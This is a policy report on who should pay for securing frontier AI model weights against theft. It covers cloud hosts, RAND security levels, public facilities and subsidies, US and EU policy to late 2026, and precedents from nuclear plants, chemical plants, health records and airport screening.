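When a developer rents computing from a cloud company, each controls part of the security, and a thief can exploit a gap between the two. The cloud company owns or leases the building and employs the guards. RAND accepts an ordinary cloud company's guards at SL2, but at SL3 it would have the developer or a high-end professional security firm do this work rather than the building's owner.

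The host also buys and repairs the machines. Under SL3, other organisations can't use the machines that hold the weights, so the host can't rent out spare time on them and will probably charge the developer for the idle hours.

Who controls the encryption keys matters more than who holds the files. If the developer controls the keys and the chips keep the weights hidden while the model runs, the host cannot read the files it stores. If the host controls the keys, the developer has to trust the host's staff. Under AWS's general rule for Bedrock, developers cannot access the accounts where AWS runs their models, so they would need AWS's records to see who had opened the files there.

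Staff checks are another likely gap. The EU code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unpublished weights. A host's technician may not count as the developer's employee or contractor. The developer can close this gap by writing the checks into its contract with the host, if the host agrees.

Monitoring requires the host and the developer to work together. The host can see that 2 terabytes left a building overnight, and the developer knows whether anyone approved a transfer. If they compare records only once a month, a thief may have weeks to use the weights before either company notices the theft.

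RAND's rule for SL3 covers all of these tasks. If a supplier's employees, code or services could reach sensitive material, including weights, the developer must confirm that the supplier's security matches its own. A developer that wants SL3 and uses three cloud providers therefore needs all three to meet it. Checking each provider takes work, which gives the developer a reason to use fewer of them.

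Past breaches show why the rule extends beyond the host. In 2022 a criminal group broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. The group gained access to 366 companies. Thieves reached the payment data of 110 million Target customers through the retailer's heating and air-conditioning system. Data centres depend heavily on cooling, so the contractor that maintains the cooling system could be a way in for someone who wants the weights.

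RAND's rule makes the developer responsible for checking its suppliers but does not settle who pays for improvements. Suppose a security measure at the host's building costs $80 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by 2 percentage points. If a theft would cost the host $1 billion in lost business and the developer $5 billion, the measure is worth $20 million a year to the host and $100 million to the developer. The developer could pay the host the full $80 million and still benefit, so a contract can fund improvements like this one without any new law.

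If the measure cost $300 million, however, the host and developer would leave it out, because together they would gain only $120 million from it, even though it is worth $1.1 billion to everyone combined. A law that applied only to the developer could still affect security at the host's building, because the developer would have to buy the extra protection or move its weights elsewhere. This works less well for a small developer, which may not bring Amazon or Microsoft enough business to persuade them to change how they run a data centre. A duty on the hosts themselves would avoid that problem.

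No major developer or host seems to have published contract terms that divide the cost of extra weight security or of a theft. A host can pass its security costs on through the price of computing, so the developer and its customers may end up paying for most of the protection, no matter who buys it. But if weights are stolen because of a failure in the host's own building, the host may lose little more than one customer unless the contract makes it pay for the failure.

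At SL4, RAND would not allow third parties any access to the weights. A host could then provide a building and electricity, but its staff could not administer the machines as Amazon's staff do for Bedrock. The developer would have to employ its own administrators at each site, which would give it a strong financial reason to limit the number of sites.

### Careless rivals and small firms

The most common objection is that a careful company would lose to careless ones, the disadvantage Nevo warned about. Anthropic's change of policy suggests this competitive pressure is real.

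A common standard removes most of this disadvantage, because every developer covered by it has to pay. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of organising one. They expect the most security, and the highest costs, from a law with inspections, government-run break-in tests and the power to suspend a company's operations. A scheme that applied only to companies selling to the federal government would cost less, but a developer could avoid it by giving up those sales. They expect weaker results from certification run by the industry, and the weakest from leaving companies to regulate themselves. These ratings are their judgement, based on case studies and interviews.

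A national standard would not bind developers abroad, so a Chinese competitor could spend less on security and offer lower prices, though many Chinese companies publish their weights and so don't need to protect them from theft. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could harm American competitiveness. But if a developer has poor security, a foreign competitor may steal its model.

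A standard could also shut out small firms. RAND's SL3 measures call for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the staff, whichever is larger. A company of 5,000 people would need 250 security specialists. A company of 60 would need 24, or two fifths of its staff, which would cost about $9.6 million a year if each one costs $400,000.

Lawmakers can spare most small firms by applying the standard only to models above a certain level of capability. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, so a start-up with an ordinary model would be exempt. The exemption also limits how long the duty lasts. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a developer might be able to relax protection of an older model within a year of release, although it would already have paid for the building.

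SB 53's revenue threshold is simpler to apply than a capability test, but it is a poorer guide to danger. A company with $400 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework, yet thieves would want its weights just as much as a larger company's. A capability test would cover this company and require it to protect its weights to the same standard as its larger competitors. It could reduce the cost by renting space in a secure facility that a host had built for several developers, if each developer had its own separate machines and the host met that standard.

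A capability test also has to give developers enough warning, because shielded halls and suitable chips take years to prepare. The EU code addresses this by requiring each developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. A small firm could use that forecast to reserve secure space. Forecasts of AI progress are often wrong, though, and a company that reached the next level sooner than it predicted would have to hold the model back or run it with too little protection.

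## The case for public money and public facilities

A law can make a developer pay for guards and shielded rooms. To defend against a foreign intelligence service, the developer also needs security clearances, classified warnings and test attacks by government hackers, which only a government can provide. Supporters of public funding want the state to supply these things and to pay part of the cost of protection that benefits everyone.

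Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Counterintelligence fits this description well. An agency that exposes a spy ring recruiting AI engineers protects every developer the ring would have approached, so a developer that paid for the work itself would be helping its competitors for free. A fence fits less well because it protects one company's building. The public also benefits from the fence, since a theft would harm outsiders, but the law could require the developer to pay for it. The case for public funding is therefore stronger for intelligence work and shared research than for securing any one company's data centre.

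### What a company cannot buy

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argues that companies will not reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI. He thinks commercial incentives might take developers to SL3, and a few to SL4. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate.

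Testing is one of his main reasons. Companies already hire people to attack their systems, but state hackers are better and can do things that hired testers legally cannot, such as planting spies among the staff, threatening people or breaking into a supplier. A developer that has faced only commercial testers does not know whether it could stop an attack by a leading state.

Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every three months. The agencies would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and sometimes start with an employee's login to see what a dishonest insider could do. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

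But the agencies might not want to use their best tools. Ladish points out that an attacker who uses an unpublished flaw risks exposing it, and that finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars. An agency that used such a flaw in a test might no longer be able to use it for spying once the developer reported it to the software's maker. If the agency held the flaw back, the test would be easier to withstand than a foreign state's attack.

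Companies also have trouble vetting their staff, partly because employment law limits how they can screen candidates. Thiergart and colleagues describe the five clearance levels in their draft SL5 standard as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is strong enough. They say the government could help through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal powers. Nevo suggests exemptions from employment law like those for nuclear plants.

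Government vetting creates its own risk, because the records it collects can be stolen. According to Ladish, the Chinese hackers who broke into the US government's personnel office took 22 million records, including answers about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. He says they could also identify CIA officers posing as diplomats, because those officers were missing from the files. A thief who stole a similar database of everyone with access to frontier weights would know whom to approach and how to pressure them.

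### Nevo's programme

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a two- or three-year effort across the government to make SL5 possible. The government would develop the tools first and could later require companies to use them, pay companies to use them, or leave the choice to each company.

Much of the work would be research and technical help. The NSA would develop better ways to audit the software that AI companies use, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund methods for rewriting insecure code. Other agencies would help hardware companies use anti-tamper technology that the government has sometimes been reluctant to share. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware, including the shipping routes where someone might interfere with a part.

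Nevo proposes secure facilities in three stages:

1. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, what legal powers it would need and which existing sites might be suitable.
2. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would fund or run small pilot sites. These would run finished models for government users but would not carry out the first long training run. Engineers could test equipment there and train staff.
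3. The government would build full-scale SL5 sites with AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies. It would own the sites and operate them through partnerships similar to those at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors generally run government-owned facilities.

The pilot sites could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it needed much stronger protection. Moving 2 terabytes of weights is easy, but the developer would also have to delete or secure every other copy. A small site could not serve the public at the same scale, so the developer would probably have to withdraw the model from most customers.

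Nevo's proposal leaves open who would hold the encryption keys at a full-scale site, which models could go there and what developers would pay. As with a commercial host, who holds the keys may matter more than who owns the building. If the government held them, it might be able to run the model without the developer's consent.

Also, a public facility reduces the number of sites only if developers delete copies they hold elsewhere. Suppose three developers each keep their most sensitive model at two sites, making six in all. If they moved all three models into one public facility and deleted the other copies, one site would remain. If they added copies there without deleting any, the total would rise to seven.

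Ladish favours centralisation because several separate projects give an attacker more points of entry, and some would be weaker than others even if all had to meet the same standard. But a shared facility would attract every state that wanted any of the three models. A flaw in its common systems could also expose all three at once, so each developer would need its own enclave and keys.

### Five forms of public support

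A government can support weight security without owning a data centre. The table compares the main options.

| Form of support | Who pays | Who holds the weights | Effect on the number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent expertise | The government pays its own staff; the company pays for repairs | The developer and its hosts, as before | None |
| Research grants | The government pays for some or all of the research; companies buy the resulting products | The developer and its hosts, as before | None at first |
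| Purchase contracts | The government, through the price | The developer, a contractor or an agency, depending on the contract | Often adds one |
| Tax credits | The company and the government share the cost | The developer and its hosts, as before | None, unless the credit makes a new site worthwhile |
| Government-owned sites | The government pays for at least the building | The machines belong to the government; control depends on the agreement | Adds one, unless developers remove copies elsewhere |

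Lending government expertise to developers is probably the easiest form of public support to start with, because a warning about a foreign spy can help a developer at all its sites without any construction. This support works only if the developer has enough skilled staff to act on it.

Research grants suit problems that no single company has enough reason to solve. Nevo wants public money to fund work on chips that resist physical attacks, at least until the technology has passed tests under realistic conditions. Such chips might eventually increase the number of sites, because developers could more safely put weights in buildings they do not control.

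The government can use a purchase contract to demand better security from a company that wants its business, but the demand may cover only the copy the government uses. A developer could then protect a model well on a classified network while leaving the same weights less secure in its commercial data centres.

Tax credits would have to be very generous to change some decisions. In the earlier example, a security measure costs $1 billion a year but is worth only $250 million a year to the developer. A 25 percent credit would reduce the cost to $750 million, so the developer would still not buy it. The credit would have to cover at least 75 percent of the cost. The credit would also go to companies that would have bought the measure anyway, and a developer without taxable profits might not benefit for years.

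### What governments had done by December 2026

US policy had moved towards lent expertise by December 2026, but there seems to have been no federal appropriation specifically for protecting developers' weights.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says its section on the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing. The government already had similar access to some models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

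The order requires safeguards against hackers and insiders while the government has access, but it does not specify whether officials would query the model remotely or receive a copy. A copy would be another set of the developer's weights that could be stolen. The order also asks officials to look for existing grant money for AI tools that find software flaws, which is a different purpose from securing weights.

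Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) came much closer to Nevo's ideas. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until 3 October to form voluntary partnerships with companies to help secure advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint test attacks, staff vetting, better protection for data centres and research that companies cannot do alone.

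The memorandum also called for a plan, due by 3 September, that should include high-security AI computing facilities. Construction depends on Congress funding it. These facilities would serve the government's own national security work, whereas Nevo also wants a place to protect developers' most important models. The memorandum separately directs agencies to set up exchanges for sharing models across several isolated networks, which could increase the number of copies.

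The government has another reason to want its own facilities, besides preventing theft. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that American security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own and could not replicate.

#### Laws and bills

Congress had already ordered some work on security standards. According to Lawfare, the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts, which will become conditions of the relevant purchase contracts. Legis1 reported that the act also directs the NSA to produce guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Neither provision, as described in these sources, pays developers to meet the standards or follow the guidance.

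A bill for the 2027 fiscal year would go further by creating a three-year pilot programme for the NSA to share threat intelligence with frontier developers, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The NSA would also have to offer companies and academics a test-bed for AI security research. In addition, it would have to review the government's process for handling software flaws it discovers and assess how well that process works for AI. The review could affect whether agencies are willing to reveal such flaws in test attacks. The committee recommended the bill in August 2026, but that recommendation did not itself create or fund any of these programmes.

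Even the law that supports ordinary sharing of cyber threat information had an uncertain future. Passed in 2015, it protects companies from some liability when they share such information with one another and the government. Without that protection, a developer's lawyers might advise it to say less about an attempted theft. Congress had extended the law only to 11 December 2026, and the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that on 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to the defence bill.

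#### Money requested for government computing

The largest sums were requests for military computing in the 2027 fiscal year:

- $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.
- $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal", a plan to expand the Pentagon's highly secure data centres and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop.
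- $4.2 billion for a new programme called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

These requests may overlap, so adding them could double-count money. The $46 billion is comparable to Nevo's estimate of "tens of billions" for SL5 facilities, but it would mainly buy computing for the armed forces. It could help secure the copies the military uses but might not improve security at developers' other sites.

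The administration sought the $46 billion and the $4.2 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress had settled neither the reconciliation request nor the Pentagon's regular budget. Democrats had just won both chambers and would take control in January, which made the reconciliation money less certain.

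#### The UK and the EU

European authorities have also relied more on advice and rules than on paying to protect weights. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published joint guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023. The UK also funds the AI Security Institute, which tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work. This is a way of lending expertise, but the tests do not show whether a spy could break into the building that holds the weights.

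Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to secure their unpublished weights, but the code provides no funding to help them do so. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a separate €20 billion fund for large AI computing sites, which it calls gigafactories. The fund's main purpose is to increase Europe's computing capacity, so it would add places where developers could put weights.

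### Paying companies that could pay for themselves

One objection to public money is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Four large technology companies could afford strong security themselves, since in the earlier worked budget it cost well under 1 percent of what they planned to invest in 2026.

But a company that can afford a measure may still not have enough reason to buy it. In the example of the $1 billion measure, the developer would be willing to pay the rest if the public contributed $750 million. Other people would gain $2.5 billion a year from the lower risk, so the subsidy would be worthwhile if the alternative were no protection.

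A legal requirement could achieve the same protection without the subsidy. Public money therefore needs a further justification, such as helping a small developer with a dangerous model or preparing for SL5 before anyone knows whether a law should require it. Public money is also easier to justify if the government wants the extra protection mainly for its own military or intelligence work.

Subsidies could also weaken companies' own security efforts. A developer that expects the government to pay for shielded halls in two years has a reason not to build them now. If the government covers every cost, the developer has little reason to look for cheaper methods. It might also take less care if it could blame government testers for missing a flaw that a thief later used.

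Cost-sharing tied to a security standard could reduce these problems. For example, the government could require developers to reach SL3 with their own money, then pay half the extra cost of reaching SL4 or SL5, the levels at which the attackers are mainly states. Developers would get the money in stages as they passed inspections and test attacks, and would have to repay some of it if their security later fell below the standard.

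The terms should also avoid rewarding extra sites. If strong security adds $5 billion to the cost of each large site, as in the worked budget, a government that covered half would give a developer $2.5 billion for one site and $7.5 billion for three. If it instead gave each developer a fixed $2.5 billion, the developer would pay the full $5 billion for security at each additional site. The government could also require developers to keep an inventory of copies and to limit where the most sensitive weights may go.

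This approach needs a standard that inspectors can apply. RAND's SL3 controls might serve for the basic level, but the draft SL5 standard still has major open questions. Until these are settled, it would be easier for a government to fund research and pilot sites than to judge whether a developer had earned an SL5 subsidy.

The terms of a subsidy would also affect competition. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that policies on automated AI research should not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Applying the same test to weight security would favour a subsidy open to every developer that met the standard, including those that had paid for strong security before the scheme began.

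### State control and a few powerful facilities

A government that owns the building could gain too much control over the models inside. Ladish supports government involvement but says he is "quite worried" about a state monopoly on such a powerful technology. He wants a partnership with ways to hold the government accountable, though he admits he has no clear plan for one.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 shows how control can pass to the state even when a company supplies the model. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier might otherwise switch off a system during a war. But the developer also could not, by itself, shut down a stolen or misused copy. The rule covers only systems used for national security missions,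 not every copy of a developer's model.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with temporary exceptions. A developer that relied on the government for secure space as well as sales would find it harder to refuse a use it considered dangerous. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests such disagreements could be serious.

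The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. How much that protects people depends on whether courts, inspectors and Congress can see what the agencies do with the models.

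Technical controls could help by splitting the key needed to load a model between the developer and the government, so that neither could start a new copy alone. The two could still agree to misuse the model, and the military might reject the arrangement because a developer could withhold its part of the key in a crisis. Split keys may therefore be better suited to a facility that protects a developer's research model than to one that runs military systems.

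Government ownership would not guarantee better security either. Ladish notes that hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI. China also stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies in the project and using them to reach others. Ladish thinks most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, partly because the government cannot match their pay. This supports having company engineers secure the software while the government supplies guards, vetting and test attacks.

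A small number of facilities could also concentrate power among companies. If the law required SL5 for the most capable models and only two buildings met it, whoever allocated space in them could decide which developers could keep competing. An established company might fill the space before a competitor was ready. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory system that could be misused this way.

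Published rules for allocating space would reduce that danger, especially if some of it were reserved for smaller developers and outside researchers. The government could also build a second facility with a different operator, though that would add another site to defend. A pilot could test these rules along with the locks and chips. Developers and officials would also learn whether they could agree on who controls access to one small building before the government spent tens of billions of dollars on large ones.

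## How other industries have divided the cost of security

Governments have already had to decide who should pay to guard things that could badly hurt outsiders. American rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health records leave most of the cost to the companies. The US government pays to guard its own plutonium, and it shares the cost of airport screening with passengers.

### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and health records

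Mitch and colleagues based their four options for securing frontier AI on case studies of American security rules, published research and 17 interviews. They chose seven sets of rules (one table lists eight) that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether companies can opt out. In early 2025, they interviewed people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration was arriving.

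| | Nuclear power plants | High-risk chemical plants | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Who checks it | The commission's inspectors, guided by reports that operators must file | The department's auditors, who review each plant's security plan | The department, through complaints, breach reports and some audits |
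| Who pays for protection | The operator | The plant's owner | Hospitals, insurers and others that hold records |
| Known results | Too little public data to judge | Some guidance became outdated, and the legal authority lapsed in 2023 | Audits found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards |

Mitch and colleagues say little about money, so the row on who pays is based on the law, which in each case puts the duty on the company. The company can presumably recover some of the cost through its prices.

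The nuclear regulator has the most power over companies, because nobody can run a plant without a licence, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. It also publishes its enforcement actions.

The chemical rules set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each site decide how to meet them. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building could lock that building and leave the rest of the campus unfenced. But officials went more than a decade without updating the guidance on computer security, and some sites found it no longer relevant. The legal authority for the rules expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce them.

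The health rules cover more than a million organisations. At one point the department had 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000. A regulator with the same staff and 15 frontier developers to oversee would have four investigators for each, so understaffing should be much easier to avoid in AI.

Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime produces the best security, because so little data is public. They have stronger evidence that companies cannot be relied on to check themselves. The health department mostly accepted organisations' own assessments until it began auditing a sample and found widespread violations. The Pentagon also let contractors vouch for their own computer security. In 2019 auditors found that some had not even required a second proof of identity at login, and the Pentagon later made many contractors hire outside assessors.

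### Four options for frontier AI

The strictest of the four options is a law that would sort developers by how much computing power they use for training. The Commerce Department would enforce it, and developers that used more than 10^26 operations would have to defend their models against attacks by nation-states.

Mitch and colleagues suggest fines starting at $10 million for a critical violation, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem, with a cap on the total, for instance 2 percent of annual revenue. Without the cap, a year of fines would exceed $1.8 billion, enough to change the decision of the developer in the earlier example, which saves $750 million a year by leaving out a security measure. But if that developer had $20 billion in revenue, the cap would limit its fines to $400 million, and it would still profit from breaking the rule unless the regulator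 also halted its training or deployment.

The option for developers that sell to federal agencies would extend an existing scheme that approves cloud services for government use. That scheme has struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies have used unapproved services in the meantime.

The electricity industry's history shows why the third option, certification run by the developers themselves, could be weak. The industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to impose penalties. An AI consortium would have no such power unless Congress granted it.

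None of the options settles who pays. Under the first three, developers would pay most of the cost, but not for services such as government test attacks, which some defence contractors already receive free. Under the fourth, voluntary cooperation, the government would pay for the help it gives, and each developer would decide how much to spend beyond that.

### Moving plutonium to fewer sites

The US Department of Energy has tried to limit the number of places that hold nuclear material, as some people want developers to do with model weights. In 2008 it kept weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium at nine laboratories and factories, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008), a report by the watchdog group POGO. One of them, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, held about a ton of the material, and roughly seven million people lived within 50 miles of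 it.

The Government Accountability Office's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) found that after nearly two years, a planning committee had drafted only two of its eight plans, and consolidation across the sites had not begun. No later count comparable to POGO's seems to be public. If nothing else changed, taking Livermore off the 2008 list would leave eight sites.

Livermore is the best-documented case. In October 2007 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees the weapons laboratories, decided to remove the material that needed the most protection. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009) reports that staff had to stabilise the material in furnaces and sealed boxes, pack it into more than 250 special containers and send it to sites that were allowed to take it. Each package of plutonium oxide took about two months to prepare. The laboratory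 estimated the cost at $41.3 million over five years, excluding inflation and unexpected problems.

According to GAO, NNSA announced the end of the removal on 21 September 2012. NNSA said the move would save taxpayers about $40 million a year, so it would have paid for itself in roughly a year. It is unclear whether the savings or the cost of the move includes extra storage and guards at the sites that received the material.

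Removing the most dangerous nuclear material from Livermore eliminated only part of the site's security costs, because the laboratory still holds classified information and smaller amounts of nuclear material. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists a physical security budget of $92 million for the laboratory in 2025 and a request of $103 million for 2027.

The plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, is another example of how expensive delay can be. It was supposed to go to Savannah River in South Carolina, but about a fifth of it was in 12-foot fuel rods that Savannah River had not planned to store. According to *Securing U.S. Nuclear Materials*, an earlier GAO review, keeping the plutonium at Hanford would cost about $85 million more each year because of stricter security requirements.

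#### Weaker security before the move

Deciding to close a site can make it less safe until the last material leaves. Once the department had chosen to empty Livermore, it cancelled security upgrades there and spent the money on the removal. In April 2008 the department's inspectors staged mock terrorist attacks, gave the guards the lowest possible rating, and identified 54 deficiencies across the laboratory's security. Months earlier, the local federal office had given the laboratory's security performance a perfect score.

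GAO reports several causes, including poor training and a change of contractor. Laboratory officials also said experienced employees left because of the decision to remove the material. Livermore later offered guards extra payments of up to $50,000 over three years to stay until the work was finished.

A developer that closed a site would face the same problem for a much shorter time. Once it had replacement chips elsewhere, it could erase the weights in days, but it would need to keep its guards and alarms at full strength until the weights were erased.

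#### Material that came back

NNSA is now reversing part of the consolidation. In May 2026 it issued a decision on expanding plutonium research at Livermore, after the study described in the Department of Energy's *DOE/EIS-0547-S1 and DOE/EIS-0547* (2026). The plan would raise the facility's limit on plutonium metal from 400 grams to 2 kilograms and add security staff, according to Strzemp (2026). In a notice quoted by DanvilleSanRamon, NNSA argued that the change would let it meet national security needs "in a timely manner".

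Two kilograms is far less than the ton Livermore once held, but the reversal suggests that a limit on sites is hard to maintain when researchers need the material nearby. The pressure to relax the limit would be greater in AI, where researchers use the weights every day.

### The fixed cost of another site

Livermore's $40 million a year is a rough guide to the cost of guarding one more high-security site. At that rate, splitting the $50 billion site in the earlier worked budget among three locations would add $400 million over five years for the two extra sites, or about 4 percent of the security budget.

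The same $200 million per site would equal 40 percent of the price of a small, $500 million hall, and would far exceed the price of a single server in a bank's basement. Livermore's experience therefore supports closing small sites to save money, but gives much less financial reason to merge large ones.

Building costs could change that result. ENR, a construction magazine, quotes a congressional staff member as saying that building inside the fence of a top-security nuclear site costs four to six times as much as building outside it. If the multiple were similar for AI sites, the 10 percent premium in the worked budget would be far too low. But nuclear buildings also need radiation shielding and special safety systems, so the multiple is probably a poor guide to the cost of protecting chips.

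Companies that hold government material may follow weaker rules than the government does. An earlier POGO report, also called *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, found that two commercial fuel plants held Energy Department material under much lower security standards than those at the department's own sites. POGO estimated that meeting the stricter standard would cost $180 million per plant. A developer that secured its own buildings but left weights with a less careful hosting partner would have a similar gap in security.

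### Airport screening after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government took over passenger screening at airports and created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to run it. The U.S. Code's *Security service fee* section (49 USC 44940) makes passengers pay towards the screeners' salaries and other security costs. Airlines owed a separate fee. The section originally limited each airline's share based on what it had spent on screening in 2000, so the government could recover some of what airlines no longer had to spend.

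Airline passengers now pay a security fee of $5.60 for a one-way trip. In the 2024 fiscal year, their fees covered $3.5 billion of the TSA's $9.8 billion in costs, according to Jacobson and Weyand (2026). Taxpayers covered the rest.

Some of the fee money does not go to security. A 2013 law requires a fixed amount to go to the government's general fund each year, including $1.64 billion in 2026. In *Airports Support SAFEGUARDS Act to Strengthen Aviation Security* (2026), ACI-NA, which represents airports and wants the money spent on them, puts the total since 2014 at more than $13 billion. If the TSA had received another $1.64 billion from fees in 2024, fees would have covered about half of its costs.

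Public funding also meant that the screeners went unpaid during a partial government shutdown in early 2026, and their absence rate tripled. Atlanta's airport told passengers to arrive four hours early. Passengers were still paying the fee, but the law did not let the government use it to pay the screeners. A government-run AI facility would need a way to pay its guards during a shutdown.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Spending Option 17* explains that the argument over raising the passenger screening fee depends on who benefits from screening. Passengers should pay more if they are the ones who benefit, while taxpayers should pay if the whole public does. The same question arises with AI security, since many of the people it protects never buy anything from an AI developer.

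A developer with $20 billion in sales could cover the $2.1 billion a year in the worked budget with a similar surcharge on its AI customers of about 10 percent. But the surcharge would be the same whether the weights were at one site or fifty, so it would not discourage extra sites the way charging developers for each site would.

### Who pays when the attacker is a foreign state

In these cases, who pays for security depends more on who owns or buys the protected thing than on who might attack it. The US government owns the plutonium in its weapons laboratories and pays to guard it. For 2027, the Department of Energy requested $1.3 billion for physical security across the sites of its National Nuclear Security Administration.

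The government rewards the contractor that runs Livermore for good security through its fee. In 2008 the company earned only $1.3 million, or 9 percent, of the incentive fee available for safe and secure operations. It missed out on about $13 million, partly because of the failed inspection. A government that hired a company to run an AI facility could write similar terms into the contract.

Defence contractors are the closest match to AI developers, because both are private companies that hold secrets foreign spies want. Contractors must meet the government's security rules to win classified work, and they can try to recover the cost through their prices. If the rules are too expensive, they can turn the work down. Many small firms told officials that the rules kept them out of defence contracting, and the government responded with free advice and training.

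Like the purchase contracts discussed earlier, these rules protect only what the contract covers. Mitch and colleagues note that AI developers can already supply models to federal agencies through approved clouds without applying the same controls to the systems where the models are developed.

A frontier developer mostly sells to the public, so under the usual pattern it would pay for its own security. But it may face the same foreign intelligence services as a weapons laboratory, whose guards the government pays for. None of these cases divides the cost in a way that such a company could simply copy. Airport screening comes closest, because users and taxpayers both contribute and the government does the work. But the government designed it mostly to stop terrorists, and screeners look for weapons rather than spies.

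### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Nuclear sites keep accounts of their material to detect losses. If a kilogram of plutonium disappears from Livermore, an inventory should reveal it, but a developer could count every authorised copy of its weights correctly and still miss a theft.

The material at Livermore was gone once the last container left, but a developer that moves its weights out of a building still has to erase the originals and any backups.

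Weights are much easier to move than plutonium, which makes consolidating copies easier but also makes consolidation easier to undo. Livermore needed five years and special trucks to move its plutonium out, while the example model could cross a fast link in under half an hour. However, an employee could undo a consolidation of stored copies in an afternoon, whereas bringing plutonium back to Livermore required an environmental study and a formal decision.

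The biggest practical difference between plutonium and model weights is how people use them. Some of Livermore's plutonium had no planned use and could be stored elsewhere, much like a developer's old checkpoints, but a popular model has to keep running on thousands of chips. Nuclear consolidation is therefore a better precedent for removing unused copies, or for isolating an unreleased research model, than for limiting the sites that serve the public.

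Health records are more like weights in one important way, since a thief can copy them and leave the originals untouched. The rules for securing health records have had disappointing results, but the regulator had far too few investigators for the number of organisations it oversaw. That experience is a good reason for a regulator of AI developers to inspect the machines that hold the weights instead of relying on the developer's own report.
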